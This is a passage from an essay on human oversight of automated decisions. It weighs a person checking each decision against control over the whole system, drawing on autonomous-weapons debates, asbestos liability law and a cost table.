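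Involved interaction has another drawback, which Chiodo and colleagues consider unavoidable. The questions make it easier to see how the machine reached its result, but the more the person and the machine influence each other, the harder it is to say whose contribution caused a mistake. They suggest that courts could learn from British cases about workers who developed mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, after exposure at several employers. Nobody could prove whose asbestos was responsible, so in 2006 Britain's highest court made each employer liable in proportion to the exposure it had caused. Parliament changed the rule for mesothelioma the same year, so that a victim can claim the full amount from any of them. Parliament's version would be more useful to someone harmed by an automated decision, who wouldn't have to work out each party's share.

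### Control over one decision or over the whole system

DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, doesn't think a person has to be involved in every decision. He first points out that people can't agree on what the loop is. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process includes switching it on and steering, but only on the loop if the process is keeping a distance from the car in front.

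In his view, control is meaningful if a person "maintains the ability to understand and shape" the system's outcomes. People can do this when designing and testing the system, operating it and supervising it, and less involvement at one stage requires more at another. He compares this to a father who lets his own four-year-old walk ahead to the road because he has taught her to stop, but stays close to a neighbour's child. Testing a system corresponds to teaching the child. A supervisor of a drone swarm may be unable to follow each drone, but she can correct the swarm when she sees some of them doing the wrong thing.

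Peter Asaro, a critic of autonomous weapons, wants a trained and well-informed person to have enough time to think about each lethal decision and to answer for it. The International Committee of the Red Cross is unsure whether control during development and deployment can make up for having little or none when a weapon selects and attacks a target.

DiNapoli responds to the fear that, without a person in each decision, nobody would answer for an individual case. He argues that responsibility lies with whoever was at fault. Suppose a commander sends a drone to attack a man in a blue hat and it kills a civilian. If many men in the area wore blue hats, the commander and the intelligence staff are mainly responsible. If the drone mistook yellow for blue, the fault may lie with the people who designed and tested it. DiNapoli admits that fault may be hard to determine in practice and that doing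 so requires good records. Putting a person in each decision immediately identifies someone to hold responsible, but the USS McCain and the Uber crash show that this person may not be at fault, or may be only one of several who are.

Another of DiNapoli's examples weakens his own case. An autonomous drone lawfully attacks a group of fighters and kills some civilians nearby, though one street further on there would have been no civilians. He uses this example to argue that people should stay in control, because a person might have waited. But a supervisor who only corrects the drones after seeing what they have done would be too late to save these civilians. Somebody would have had to foresee the situation and tell the drone to wait, or be watching that attack.

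Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take a position between the two. They agree that control doesn't require someone to be close to the event, but they doubt that following official procedures is enough. A commander who has to consider a weapon's accuracy, its software's resistance to tampering and the training of its operators may not really understand what she is deploying. Leins and Kaspersen go further and argue that no single person can understand all the parts of a complex system. They are right, but control doesn't require such complete understanding. As DiNapoli says, a soldier can use a mortar without knowing Newton's physics, as long as its developers understood how it works.

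Control over the whole system therefore has to consist of things an outsider can check. Somebody has to set the system's goals and limits, test it under realistic conditions, watch its results, and be able to shut it down without causing other harm. That person also needs the knowledge and motives that Sterz and colleagues require of an individual overseer. Otherwise the human still has only nominal control, at the beginning of the process instead of the end.

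### What each choice costs

The cost of checking every decision rises with the number of decisions, while much of the cost of controlling the whole system is fixed. For example, a two-minute check might cost $2 per decision, while a team that sets limits, runs tests and can shut the system down might cost $500,000 a year. A company could also let people appeal a decision to a named employee who can reverse it. If people appeal 1% of decisions and each review costs $30, appeals add 30 cents per decision.

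| Decisions a year | Person in each decision | Control over the whole system | Whole system plus review of contested decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | $100,000 | $500,000 | $515,000 |
| 250,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $575,000 |
| 1 million | $2 million | $500,000 | $800,000 |
| 10 million | $20 million | $500,000 | $3.5 million |

These prices are assumptions, but they explain why a small lender may prefer to check every loan and a large insurer will not. The option in the last column costs more than only controlling the system as a whole, but it gives people who object to a decision someone who must answer for it. Contesting a decision afterwards doesn't help when the harm is irreversible, as when an attack kills someone, so a person has to decide beforehand, if there is time.

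Besides adding wages, having a person in each decision can make a system work worse. McCoy and colleagues imagine self-driving cars that cross a junction at high speed because each can predict what the others will do. If people could take over at any moment, every car would have to allow for that, which could make the junction slower or more dangerous even if each person made a good decision. A network switch forwards data thousands of times a second, so a human check on each decision would make it too slow to be useful.

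Control over the whole system is riskier when a fault spreads. At 10 million decisions a year, a bad setting that affects 1% of cases causes about 1,900 wrong decisions a week. A company that relies on this kind of control must pay for people who will notice the fault quickly, and must give them the authority to stop the system while it is still making money.
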